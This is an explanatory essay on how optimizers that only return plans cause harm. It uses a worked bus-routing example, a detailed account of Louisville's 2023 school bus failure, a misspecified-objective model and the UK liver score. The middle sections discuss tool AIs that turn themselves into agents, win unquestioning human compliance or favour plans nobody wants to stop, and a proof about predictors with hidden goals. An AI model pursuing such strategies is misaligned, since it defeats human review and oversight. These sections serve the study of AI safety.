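# How harm arises from optimizers that only return plans

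## What plan-only optimizers are and why they seem safe

A *plan-only optimizer* is a system that searches for the best-scoring plan and returns it, leaving people to decide what to do with it and to carry it out. Navigation software that displays a route fits this definition, but a self-driving car doesn't, because it also follows the route. Since the 1950s, airlines, factories and public agencies have used software for mathematical optimization, which is the search for the best option among many under fixed conditions. They have used it to route vehicles, staff flights, lay out circuits and, more recently, pick which molecules a laboratory should make. Many of these programs are plan-only optimizers that return a timetable or a drawing.

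*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a standard classification in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A plan-only optimizer selects the decision but doesn't implement it. This seems safe because nothing happens until a person has read the plan. But the Louisville school bus plan of 2023 kept some children from getting home until late in the evening, even though the software only produced the plan.

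### A bus route solved by hand

Google's *Get Started with OR-Tools for C++*, the manual for a free optimization library, defines the basic terms using the example of a delivery company. The *objective* is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the cost of all the trucks' routes. A *constraint* is a condition that every returned plan must satisfy, such as a weight limit per truck. A plan that meets all the constraints is *feasible*, and a feasible plan with the best objective value is *optimal*. AMPL's online textbook *Mathematical Optimization* writes X for the set of feasible plans and f for the objective. When f is to be minimized, a plan x in X is optimal if f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y in X.

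Suppose one bus leaves a garage, collects a child at each of three stops and drives to the school. The drive from the garage takes 4 minutes to stop A, 11 to B and 14 to C. Between stops, A to B takes 9 minutes, A to C 13 and B to C 8. The school is 7 minutes from A, 11 from B and 12 from C. The objective is to minimize total driving time, under the constraint that no child rides for more than 30 minutes. The child picked up first always has the longest ride, which equals the total driving time minus the drive from the garage.

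| Order of stops | Total driving (minutes) | Longest ride (minutes) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 + 9 + 8 + 12 = 33 | 29 | yes |
| A, C, B | 4 + 13 + 8 + 11 = 36 | 32 | no |
| B, A, C | 11 + 9 + 13 + 12 = 45 | 34 | no |
| B, C, A | 11 + 8 + 13 + 7 = 39 | 28 | yes |
| C, A, B | 14 + 13 + 9 + 11 = 47 | 33 | no |
| C, B, A | 14 + 8 + 9 + 7 = 38 | 24 | yes |

The optimal order is A, B, C. A limit of 25 minutes would rule out every order except C, B, A, which adds five minutes of driving.

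Under the optimal plan, the child who boards at Stop A spends 29 minutes on the bus, though the stop is seven minutes from the school. A parent would notice this at once, but the limit allows it and the objective has no term for the length of a child's ride. AMPL calls a model "always flawed" and says the challenge is to make it useful anyway.

Three stops can be visited in six orders, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in more than two quintillion, so real programs use shortcuts instead of listing them all. Some shortcuts guarantee an optimal plan, some guarantee a plan within a known margin of the optimum, and some only tend to find good plans. When several plans are nearly equally good, the choice among them can depend on the algorithm.

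Larger problems have the same parts. A school district's routing program takes pupils' addresses, school start times, the road network and the number of buses, and returns routes with a time for every stop. A crew rostering program takes the flight schedule, the staff's qualifications and home bases, and the legal limits on duty and rest, and returns a month's schedule for each person. A chip placement program takes a list of circuit blocks and the wires that must join them, and returns a position on the silicon for every block. A drug design program takes measurements on known molecules, or the shape of a target protein, and returns new structures, usually ranked by a predicted property such as how tightly they bind.

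### From objective to execution

A plan goes through eight steps. Someone chooses an objective and constraints, and someone assembles the data. The program searches, then presents the result as a map, a table or a ranked list. Someone reviews the plan, and someone with authority, often a different person, approves it. Drivers, crews, engineers or chemists execute it. When the plan goes wrong, they or the planners revise it. A *channel* is a step at which harm can enter.

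Harm can come from the objective when the score leaves out something people want, as with the child at stop A, or when it relies on a poor *proxy*, a quantity that planners score because the result they care about is too slow or expensive to measure. It can also come from a wrong or missing fact in the data, such as a road closure. Search tends to remove *slack*, the spare time, staff or capacity that lets a plan absorb a disturbance, because slack usually takes time or money and seldom improves the score. For example, the order A, B, C has one minute to spare.

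When a plan is presented, harm can come from *plan opacity*, the difficulty of telling from the plan why the program chose it, what it assumes and how it could fail. During review, harm can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants, which experimenters have measured in several professions. Approval becomes *rubber-stamp approval* when the person who signs lacks the time, information or authority to reject the plan. During execution, people may follow a faulty plan exactly, or they may make an *override*, a change of their own to the plan, and break something that the rest of it relied on. Harm can also come from slow revision, when a plan stays in force after people know about its fault.

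### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known argument for trusting systems that only return plans comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). It explains why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

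Karnofsky held that a general AI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than one in agent mode, because a tool has no goal that a false answer could serve, so its user has no reason to expect trickery. He also thought such a system would not be hard to build, since programmers can usually separate the code that scores options from the code that carries them out, and omit the second. When some critics worried that a tool would do dangerous things to gather data, he answered that it would treat its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe, predetermined ways of collecting more. Otherwise, it would explain what further data it suggests gathering and why. People could give it more freedom to collect data over time, as tests showed that particular human checks were no longer needed.

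This is a good argument about deception, at least for software like Google Maps, but it gives less assurance about error. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, and a fixed D is out of date as soon as a road closes. The person who reads the plan protects against such errors only if they can see the fault, recognize it as a fault and are free to reject the plan. Elsewhere in the essay, Karnofsky remarked of autonomous AI that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and a month-long crew roster is also a complex plan.

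### Can a reader judge the plan?

In *Tools versus agents*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued against the idea that a person could just pick the good plan from a list. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The list might contain endless variations on killing or lobotomizing everyone, and no acceptable plans. These plans would not look monstrous, because an efficient plan would consist of steps like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician", and the reader would depend on the tool's own summary to learn what the steps would lead to. Armstrong concluded that writing this summary is nearly the whole problem.

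Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* makes the same point with less exotic cases. When Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree with billions of positions. When a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can check unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. The worry also applies to software in daily use, because a chip layout or a roster for thousands of crew members is too large to check by eye.

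Armstrong also argued that a search for effective plans will favour those that nobody wants to stop, including misleading ones, because a plan that people abandon halfway achieves nothing. Commenters under his essay noted that this depends on whether P takes into account how people react to the plan. If a bridge-design tool scores each design by its strength, the reader's reaction doesn't affect the score. If it scores each design by the chance that a sturdy bridge gets built once the operators have read the proposal, a more persuasive proposal can score higher. A contributor to a related thread, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, similarly wrote that a tool keeps the optimization of the answer separate from the optimization of its presentation. Most routing and rostering programs are on the safe side of this distinction, since they score minutes and wages.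 A vendor who tuned one on how often dispatchers accept its plans would push it towards producing persuasive plans.

### Plans with effects, and tools that become agents

Karnofsky's distinction also assumes that a plan does nothing until someone chooses to act on it. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks this boundary is mostly fictional. People ask for driving directions in order to follow them. When Google Maps or Waze advises many drivers, the advice changes the traffic, and routes that each make sense for one driver can slow down a whole area. Gwern cites Braess's paradox, in which a new road lengthens everyone's trip because each driver takes the route that is fastest for them. A driver reviewing a single route could not catch this problem, because it comes from the combined effect of all the routes.

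Gwern also doubts that the human check will last. The more people trust a tool, the less they check it, and checking takes time. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process, so each improvement in the program strengthens the case for dropping the review. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

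Plenty of software acts without asking. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without requesting permission. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the laboratories are trying to make their general-purpose AI systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The pressure is uneven across software, though, and spreadsheets, for example, have stayed passive for more than forty years.

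In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong suggested that, for almost any goal, the best plan a clever tool could find is to turn itself into an agent. A subtler plan would have people consult it often and always comply. A tool can find such plans only if its search includes plans in which it plays a part. A bus routing program can't find them because it returns only orders of stops, none of which includes the program. But people can bring about the subtler outcome without the software planning it, if they keep the approval step but stop reading what they approve. The system then acts through them, although it is still formally a tool.

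### Prediction without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues later proposed a more radical version of Karnofsky's idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. They argue that dangerous agency combines intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the output to probabilities and tries to eliminate the goals. Karnofsky's tool, like every plan-only optimizer, still looks for the action that maximizes P. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely a given route is to keep a child on the bus for more than 30 minutes, leaving something else to choose the route. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do and feeding it the results of each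 action.

A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, which partly answers Gwern's point about traffic. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share, before training, that dangerous predictors make up at any one level of training error. C is the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both are small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training selects for such answers.

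The proof concerns hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A bus plan built on a wrong travel time is such a mistake, so their programme would not prevent it even if it fully succeeded. They also write that whether the data reveal the relevant hazards is a separate question. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement that includes independent verification and operational controls.

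### Telling one channel from another

If harm can arise without scheming, someone has to work out which step introduced it. The natural test is to fix one step, leave the others unchanged, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Each channel through which harm can arise leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Step | Channel | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Omitted goal or poor proxy | The data were right, people followed the plan, it scored well, and the result was still bad |
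| Data | Wrong or missing data | The same program, run again on corrected data, returns a plan that avoids the harm |
| Search | Lost slack | Ordinary small delays spread through the plan, and a slightly costlier plan would have absorbed them |
| Presentation | Plan opacity | The warning sign was in the system's files and absent from what the reviewer saw |
| Review | Automation bias | Reviewers who see the suggestion miss faults that similar reviewers catch without it |
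| Approval | Rubber-stamp approval | Dated records show a signature with no time to read, or over written warnings |
| Execution | Blind following or harmful override | People carried on against plain signs on the spot, or departed from a plan that would have worked |
| Revision | Slow correction | Reports of the fault came early enough for someone to fix it |

Often several repairs pass the test. Suppose roadworks lengthen the drive from B to C from 8 minutes to 11, but the program's table still has 8. The program returns A, B, C, and the child at stop A rides for 32 minutes, which is over the limit. With the correct figure, it would have returned C, B, A, with a longest ride of 27 minutes. It would have returned the same route with the wrong figure if the planning limit had been 25 minutes, to leave some slack. A dispatcher who knew about the roadworks could also have rejected the first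 plan. The data, the missing slack and the review all contributed to the harm, so it would be arbitrary to name one of them as the cause.

The test can also miss a step that contributed to the harm. If a bridge on the route is closed and the bus has no driver, fixing only one problem still leaves the children waiting, so an investigator has to try fixes in combination. A late bus also counts against an optimized timetable only if another timetable, perhaps the old one drawn up by hand, would have done better on the same day. To check this, an investigator needs the objective, the input data and the alternatives that the planners rejected, which public incident records seldom contain.

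## The Louisville school bus plan of 2023, step by step

Jefferson County Public Schools, the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, has about 93,000 pupils. It hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company that grew out of an MIT project for Boston's schools, to choose new school starting times and bus routes. The plan took effect on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year. Louisville Public Media (2023), the local public broadcaster, reported that many parents called the police about missing children and that the last pupil got home just before 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools. Younger pupils returned on 18 August and high school pupils on 21 August, according to Government Technology's *Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools*.

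The school board hired the consulting firm Prismatic Services to find out what had happened. Its audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, came out in March 2024. Prismatic conducted 101 interviews, surveyed the principals and obtained the spreadsheet in which the district and AlphaRoute recorded the objective and constraints. AlphaRoute and the district dispute parts of the audit.

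### Fewer drivers and more journeys

The district was short of drivers. A spokesman told Government Technology that it had 650 drivers in August 2022 and 600 a year later. It had ended the previous school year with 731 routes. Under a new policy, families in western Louisville could choose between a nearby school and a distant one, and pupils already at a school could stay there. Buses therefore had to serve both the old school boundaries and the new ones. Staff estimated that this would take 100 extra routes, and AlphaRoute used its model to estimate 125.

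Each bus had to make more runs so that fewer drivers could cover more journeys. A run is one trip that takes a school's children to school or back. Schools also had to start at different times so that one bus could serve several in turn. Drivers had been used to two runs each morning and two each afternoon. In January 2024, under the new plan, 358 buses made three runs in the morning and 306 made four in the afternoon.

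### How the objective became the bus count

AlphaRoute began in 2021 by asking the district for its objective and constraints. The district's primary objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and it gave later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. In its note beside this answer, AlphaRoute first wrote "reduce bus count", then included moving most middle and high school start times to after 8 a.m. It did not mention crowding or ride length.

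Prismatic blames AlphaRoute for this. But the district had hired the company to reduce the number of drivers it needed, and one of the district's answers allowed different morning and afternoon routes "as needed to reduce bus count". AlphaRoute optimized for the part of the request that was easiest to score, so crowding and ride length could affect the plan only as constraints, as ride length did in the three-stop example.

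The limit on pupils per bus fell from 66 to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools. The limit on ride time rose. The district had written that its target used to be 60 minutes but that the shortage had forced it to allow more. AlphaRoute set the limit at 70 minutes for most pupils and 90 for those at magnet schools, which draw children from the whole district. Only some of the older pupils started later, because 22 middle and high schools still began at 7:40.

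### Halved stop times

AlphaRoute also changed several figures that determined how long a run would take on paper.

| Input | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time per pupil getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
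| Wait at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The question marks are the district's own, and Prismatic takes them as a sign that whoever filled in the form did not know the real figures. The spreadsheet contains no measurements to support either column. According to WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*, AlphaRoute replied that most of the problems attributed to it came from direct guidance or approvals by district staff, or from the district's timelines.

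On a hypothetical run with 15 stops and 45 pupils, the bus stands still for 15 × 60 + 45 × 10 = 1,350 seconds (22.5 minutes) under the district's figures, and 15 × 30 + 45 × 5 = 675 seconds (11.25 minutes) under AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses are right, the bus falls 11.25 minutes behind on every run, and about 34 minutes behind over three. It is scheduled to arrive five minutes before the bell, so it reaches the first school about six minutes after the bell and the third almost 29 minutes after. With the 15-minute margin the district had suggested, it would have reached the first school on time and the third about 19 minutes late.

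AlphaRoute's plan had 33,363 stops and 567 buses for about 62,700 eligible pupils. If half of those stops were in the morning, the average bus made about 29 stops for 111 pupils before school, and the shortfall was about 24 minutes.

Another constraint failed because an exception was treated as normal. The district's answers allowed buses to reach a school up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after dismissal. Some staff told Prismatic they believed AlphaRoute knew this was for exceptional cases, but in its reports the company treated it as generally acceptable. A 40-minute limit lets every bus use all 40 minutes unless another constraint restricts how many can.

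### Pupils who never rode

The program planned for every pupil eligible for a bus, because nobody had given it a count of actual riders. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the board had approved the starting times. The district counted riders once a year, as the state required, and one of its leaders told Prismatic that it otherwise relied on "gut feeling". The state's figure for 2022–23 was about 50,300 riders a day, or 53% of enrolment, although staff had told the board that the district carried about 70%.

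This error had the opposite effect from the short stop times. A half-empty bus has room for more children and can often pass a stop where nobody is waiting. Accurate counts might have produced a plan with fewer buses or more time for each run. Prismatic points to Anne Arundel County in Maryland, where planners used real ridership to assign more pupils to a bus than it had seats. That district needed 519 buses for about 64,100 eligible pupils, while Louisville needed 554 in the morning for slightly fewer pupils.

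### What the district could see

In January 2023, AlphaRoute told the district that it had a solution with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". It attached a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road throughout the day. The district did not learn how many students would have longer rides, how long those rides would be, how many buses each school would need or how many hours each driver would work. The board approved the start times on 28 March, and AlphaRoute finished its first round of routes in May.

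Transport staff normally finish reviewing routes by 1 July. By Prismatic's account, AlphaRoute delivered incomplete routes on 10 July and final ones on 17 July, just over three weeks before school opened. John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media that a package delivered in May was meant to be final, and that the district then asked for another based on new pupil data. The district sent that data on 13 June in an email headed "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario". In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that the May files were incomplete and were meant to let staff check stop locations. The email confirms that by mid-June the district expected another version, but it doesn't show what the May package was for.

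The people best able to judge the routes had little part in planning them. The transport director asked to join the planning months before August, but the leadership refused. Colleagues told Prismatic that the director was fairly new and had other problems, and some thought the department's specialists lacked experience or would not be objective. When the coordinators who run the bus yards saw the routes in mid-July, they found pupils without stops, buses without afternoon schedules and runs that were too long. A few routes crossed into Indiana and doubled back. The coordinators worked 35 days in a row to repair the plan.

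### Five thousand added stops

During those weeks, the number of stops rose 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, said that new pupils had enrolled, parents had asked for different stops, and staff "did not properly add the time that was needed" for drivers to serve them (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023, *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*). AlphaRoute gave the same explanation for the missing time.

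Prismatic argues that many of the additions repaired AlphaRoute's own omissions. It estimates that about 1,500 pupils who had stayed at their old schools had no stops, which accounts for 3,000 of the additions. It also says the plan almost entirely missed two schools. Hanlon called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" and told Louisville Public Media that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Prismatic's estimates for all types of omission add up to 5,018 stops. If that total were right, almost none of the additions could have come from the new enrolments and parents' requests that Pollio described, so the estimates are probably too high, or some overlap.

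Both sides agree that the added stops did harm, and the way staff added them helps explain why. Coordinators estimated the extra minutes with Google Maps or Waze. They had no list of which other yard handled the rest of a bus's runs, so someone who added a stop for a forgotten child could make the bus late for two more schools without warning anyone. The time spent standing at the added stops was fairly small, though. About 2,500 extra morning stops across 567 buses is between four and five per bus, or less than five minutes at the district's 60 seconds per stop. Unless the detours were long, the halved stop times delayed the average bus more than the added stops did.

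### Why the plan went ahead

Many people expected problems. In Prismatic's survey, 77% of principals recalled having major concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly all of those with concerns told someone. The district had principals enter problems in a shared spreadsheet, but they didn't believe anyone in the central office was reviewing the entries systematically. When one school's staff noticed that some buses were not due until more than an hour after dismissal, they were told, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school". Pollio later admitted that drivers had called the routes "too far and too hard", according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS officials working to fix bus fiasco as students return to school* (2023). Several days before school opened, the district's leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they could expect buses to be 20 to 30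 minutes late.

Few staff kept notes of why they made decisions, so the reasons for going ahead have to be inferred. At a briefing on 25 July, covered by WDRB (2023), Pollio argued that the new plan would get children to class on time. Under the old plan, some had been arriving at 6:30 a.m. and staying until 6 p.m. Pollio expected a "learning curve" and some "kinks and hiccups". The list of 70 schools fits that expectation, because a district might tolerate half-hour delays for a week or two. The president of the drivers' union, who said that many people had foreseen problems, didn't think anyone had known it would be this bad.

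By then, the district also had no alternative to the plan. The old plan needed about 730 routes, but there were only about 600 drivers. Families had already received new starting times, and Prismatic found no backup plan for late delivery. The district had intended to try new times at a small number of schools in August 2022, but it dropped the trial and changed everything at once in 2023. A few weeks of real runs would have shown whether 30 seconds per stop was enough.

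The board did not know how few drivers there would be. Staff had wanted 650 drivers, but as early as November 2022 they forecast about 550. Prismatic found no sign that they told the board. With that many drivers, a plan for 567 buses would have had none to spare even if every driver came to work.

### From the first day to the following summer

On 9 August, 68% of morning arrivals came after the school's opening bell, according to satellite tracking. The share was 45% for schools that started at 7:40, 74% for those at 8:40 and 82% for those at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57% of arrivals came after dismissal, and 16% came more than 45 minutes after it. Some of these records may be wrong, because bus depots near schools can produce false readings. Short stop times would make lateness rise through the morning, but so would any delay that carries over from one run to the next. Drivers also had unfamiliar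 route sheets, which were 30 pages or more instead of about 12 and lacked directions from the bus yard to the first stop.

The routes largely stayed in use for the rest of the school year. In March 2024, Rob Fulk, who had become chief operations officer after the crisis, wrote to the board that the last bus finished at about 7 p.m. on average. Prieto had just told the board that the district was only 17 drivers short, which Fulk called "patently false". The district did have 552 drivers for 569 routes, but Prieto's figure did not allow for absences. On a typical day 52 drivers were absent, which left 69 routes uncovered.

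For the next school year, the district drew its own routes, ended bus service to most magnet schools and allowed no route changes between 22 July and 8 August, as WHAS11 reported.

### The replies to the audit

AlphaRoute also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because both companies advise school districts on starting times and routes. Prieto answered that Prismatic sells neither algorithms nor routing software, and that its bid had disclosed its work in Anne Arundel County. The accusation has some merit, because several board members wanted to hire Prismatic to help with the next year's routes after hearing its findings. This is a reason to be cautious about how the audit divides the blame and estimates missing stops. It matters less for the finding that the inputs changed, which AlphaRoute does not dispute, although it disputes who approved the changes.

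The district's management accepted 16 of 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. Management objected mostly to what Prieto had told the board, including the suggestion that staff could still have shortened delays without cutting services.

Some early reports blamed artificial intelligence. AlphaRoute denied using any in its work for the district, in a statement quoted in WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*. Whether the program counts as AI makes little difference to the explanation, because any program given a figure of 30 seconds per stop will plan too many stops if they actually take 60.

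AlphaRoute had already run into trouble in Ohio. Loller and colleagues reported that Columbus began using its routes in autumn 2022, couldn't adjust them quickly enough with the company's software, and returned to its previous software during the school year. Cincinnati, which hired AlphaRoute in April 2022, was dissatisfied with the results and had to reroute its buses and inspect every stop. Prismatic faults Louisville for not checking references. A check before the first contract, in June 2021, could not have uncovered either problem because both arose later. But the district made further agreements with AlphaRoute in November 2022 and March 2023, and by then a call to Columbus might have revealed the trouble there.

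### Which step failed

| Channel | Failure in Louisville | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted goal | The bus count replaced shorter rides | Strong: both versions are in the spreadsheet, though the district also wanted fewer buses |
| Wrong or missing data | Unmeasured stop times, no rider counts, pupils without stops | Strong for the first two; AlphaRoute disputes how many pupils it missed |
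| Lost slack | More runs per bus, thin margins before the bell, no spare drivers | Strong: lateness grew from one starting time to the next |
| Plan opacity | Charts of bus numbers without ride lengths or drivers' hours | Strong: staff confirmed what they had not received |
| Automation bias | Leaders may have trusted the program too much | Weak |
| Rubber-stamp approval | The board approved starting times before the routes existed, and leaders opened schools despite written warnings | Strong: the dates are on record |
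| Harmful override | Staff added stops without adding time | Strong: the district and AlphaRoute agree |
| Slow correction | Warnings in July changed little, and the routes largely stayed in use all year | Strong, though a shortage of drivers limited what anyone could fix |

The main evidence for automation bias is a remark by Aaron Schecter, who studies it at the University of Georgia. He told Loller and colleagues that people "were wooed by something that seemed sophisticated", but he had not examined AlphaRoute's software. Principals, drivers and coordinators found faults in the program's routes within days of seeing them, so the larger problem was that they saw the routes late and had no power to stop them.

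Correcting the stop times alone would probably not have got everyone home on time. At 60 seconds per stop, the plan would have required more buses than the district had drivers for, unless accurate rider counts had freed enough buses. But the shortage would have appeared in the plan months before the first day of school, and the board would have had to decide openly which pupils would lose their bus. It made that decision in April 2024, when it voted to cut buses to magnet schools.

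## Objectives that leave out what people want

Louisville's school district wanted shorter rides, but AlphaRoute's program minimized the number of buses. If something people want is neither in the objective nor protected by a constraint, losing it doesn't lower the score, so a search will trade it away whenever that improves the score, even slightly. Researchers call this *objective misspecification*. Better search can make the loss larger because it finds more of these trades.

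### A clinic with 100 hours to divide

Suppose a clinic has 100 nurse hours a week to divide between appointments and follow-up calls. Each extra hour on either does less good than the one before, so let the benefit of x hours of appointments and y hours of calls be √x + √y. Software plans the week using an objective that counts only appointment hours, because nobody has measured what the calls achieve.

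| Appointments (hours) | Calls (hours) | Score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The clinic starts in the top row, with too few appointments, so the first changes help. The benefit peaks at 50 hours, returns to its starting level at 80, and falls well below that in the optimal plan, which has no calls. The score rises steadily throughout, even as the benefit falls. A manager who checked the results at 50 hours would conclude that the objective was good.

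Requiring at least 30 hours of calls would produce a plan with a benefit of 13.8, which is better than the starting point. A minimum of 20 hours would leave the clinic no better off than before, and a minimum of 80 would prevent any change. Someone has to choose the minimum, but in this example nobody knows what the calls are worth.

### When an incomplete objective must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of omission is certain to cause harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. A utility function U measures how good a state is for that person. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The optimizer's objective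 increases with J of the attributes and ignores the rest. The optimizer changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until its objective is as high as possible.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

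That may be tolerable, because the clinic still gets a benefit of 10 without any calls. The main theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss, which is that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually drives utility to or below any given level, however low.

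The proof starts from the state that scores highest among those with utility of at least u. Lowering the omitted attribute frees resources that can be spent on a scored one, which produces a state with a higher score. The optimizer's highest-scoring states must therefore have utility below u, whatever search algorithm it uses. The condition is also necessary, because without it the loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

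Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none can fall below zero, optimizing only two of them leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their own calculations, optimizing any two attributes eventually left utility lower than at the start.

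### How real planning problems differ

Losses can be unlimited only if some good can fall without limit, and most goods in planning can't. A clinic can't make fewer than zero calls, for example, and laws often set a higher minimum. Goods left out of the objective may still fall to their minimum, so the harm depends on how bad that minimum is.

The model also assumes that all goods compete for the same resources, but many improve together. A shorter bus route saves fuel, wages and children's time. In the three-stop bus problem, minimizing driving time also ruled out the three routes with the longest rides, although the objective did not include the children's ride times.

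Real programs also choose from a finite set of plans and often stop at one that is good enough. A weak program might have stopped at 50 hours of appointments and helped the clinic. Replacing it with a stronger one could cause harm even though nobody changed the objective.

Finally, the model has one person with one utility function. A public planner serves many people, and leaving something out of the objective may benefit some of them and harm others.

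### Constraints and repeated correction

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the objective weighs the remaining attributes as the person does, any increase in the score then makes the person better off. But this requires a list of everything the objective omits, and it can block useful changes, as in the clinic, where it would keep the calls at 80 hours.

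Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly. This alone gives no guarantee, since an optimizer might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next review. In that worst case, the safest choice is to switch the optimizer off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimizer wastes nothing, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the scored ones. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. If the objective contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, weighted as the person values them, small improvements in the score also improve utility. The person then recalculates the sensitivities and chooses again.

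In the clinic, the sensitivity of appointments starts at 1/(2√20), or about 0.11, and that of calls at 1/(2√80), or about 0.06, so appointments are the right thing to score at first. The sensitivities become equal at 50 hours each, and the manager should stop moving hours there. The manager would notice this by reviewing after every ten hours moved, but not if a single plan moved all 80 hours at once. The guarantee holds only if the world changes slowly compared with the reviews, and a new timetable or roster often changes everything in one day.

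### The UK's liver score

Since March 2018, the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by an explicit objective. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared allocation by need, utility and benefit. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life.

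NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as M2 − M1, where M2 is the patient's estimated survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, and M1 is their estimated survival over the same five years on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score comes first.

The score only ranks patients, and clinicians decide whether to accept each offer. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), patients who received any named offers had a median of two, and one patient had 34. The scheme covers only livers from donors declared brain dead. Livers from donors whose circulation had stopped made up about a quarter of transplants, and centres still choose who receives them. But a patient who never ranks near the top gets no named offer for a clinician to accept.

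The five-year horizon leaves out every year of life after the fifth. Suppose a young patient would live two and a half years without a transplant and 25 with one, while an older patient would live nine months without one and 12 years with one. Over a lifetime, a transplant gives the young patient 22.5 more years and the older patient 11.25. If only the first five years count, the young patient gains 2.5 years and the older patient gains 4.25, so the older patient ranks first.

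*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern in scores modelled from the records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit. UKELD is the UK's measure of liver disease severity.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant (days) | 861 | 263 |
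| Predicted survival with a transplant (days) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

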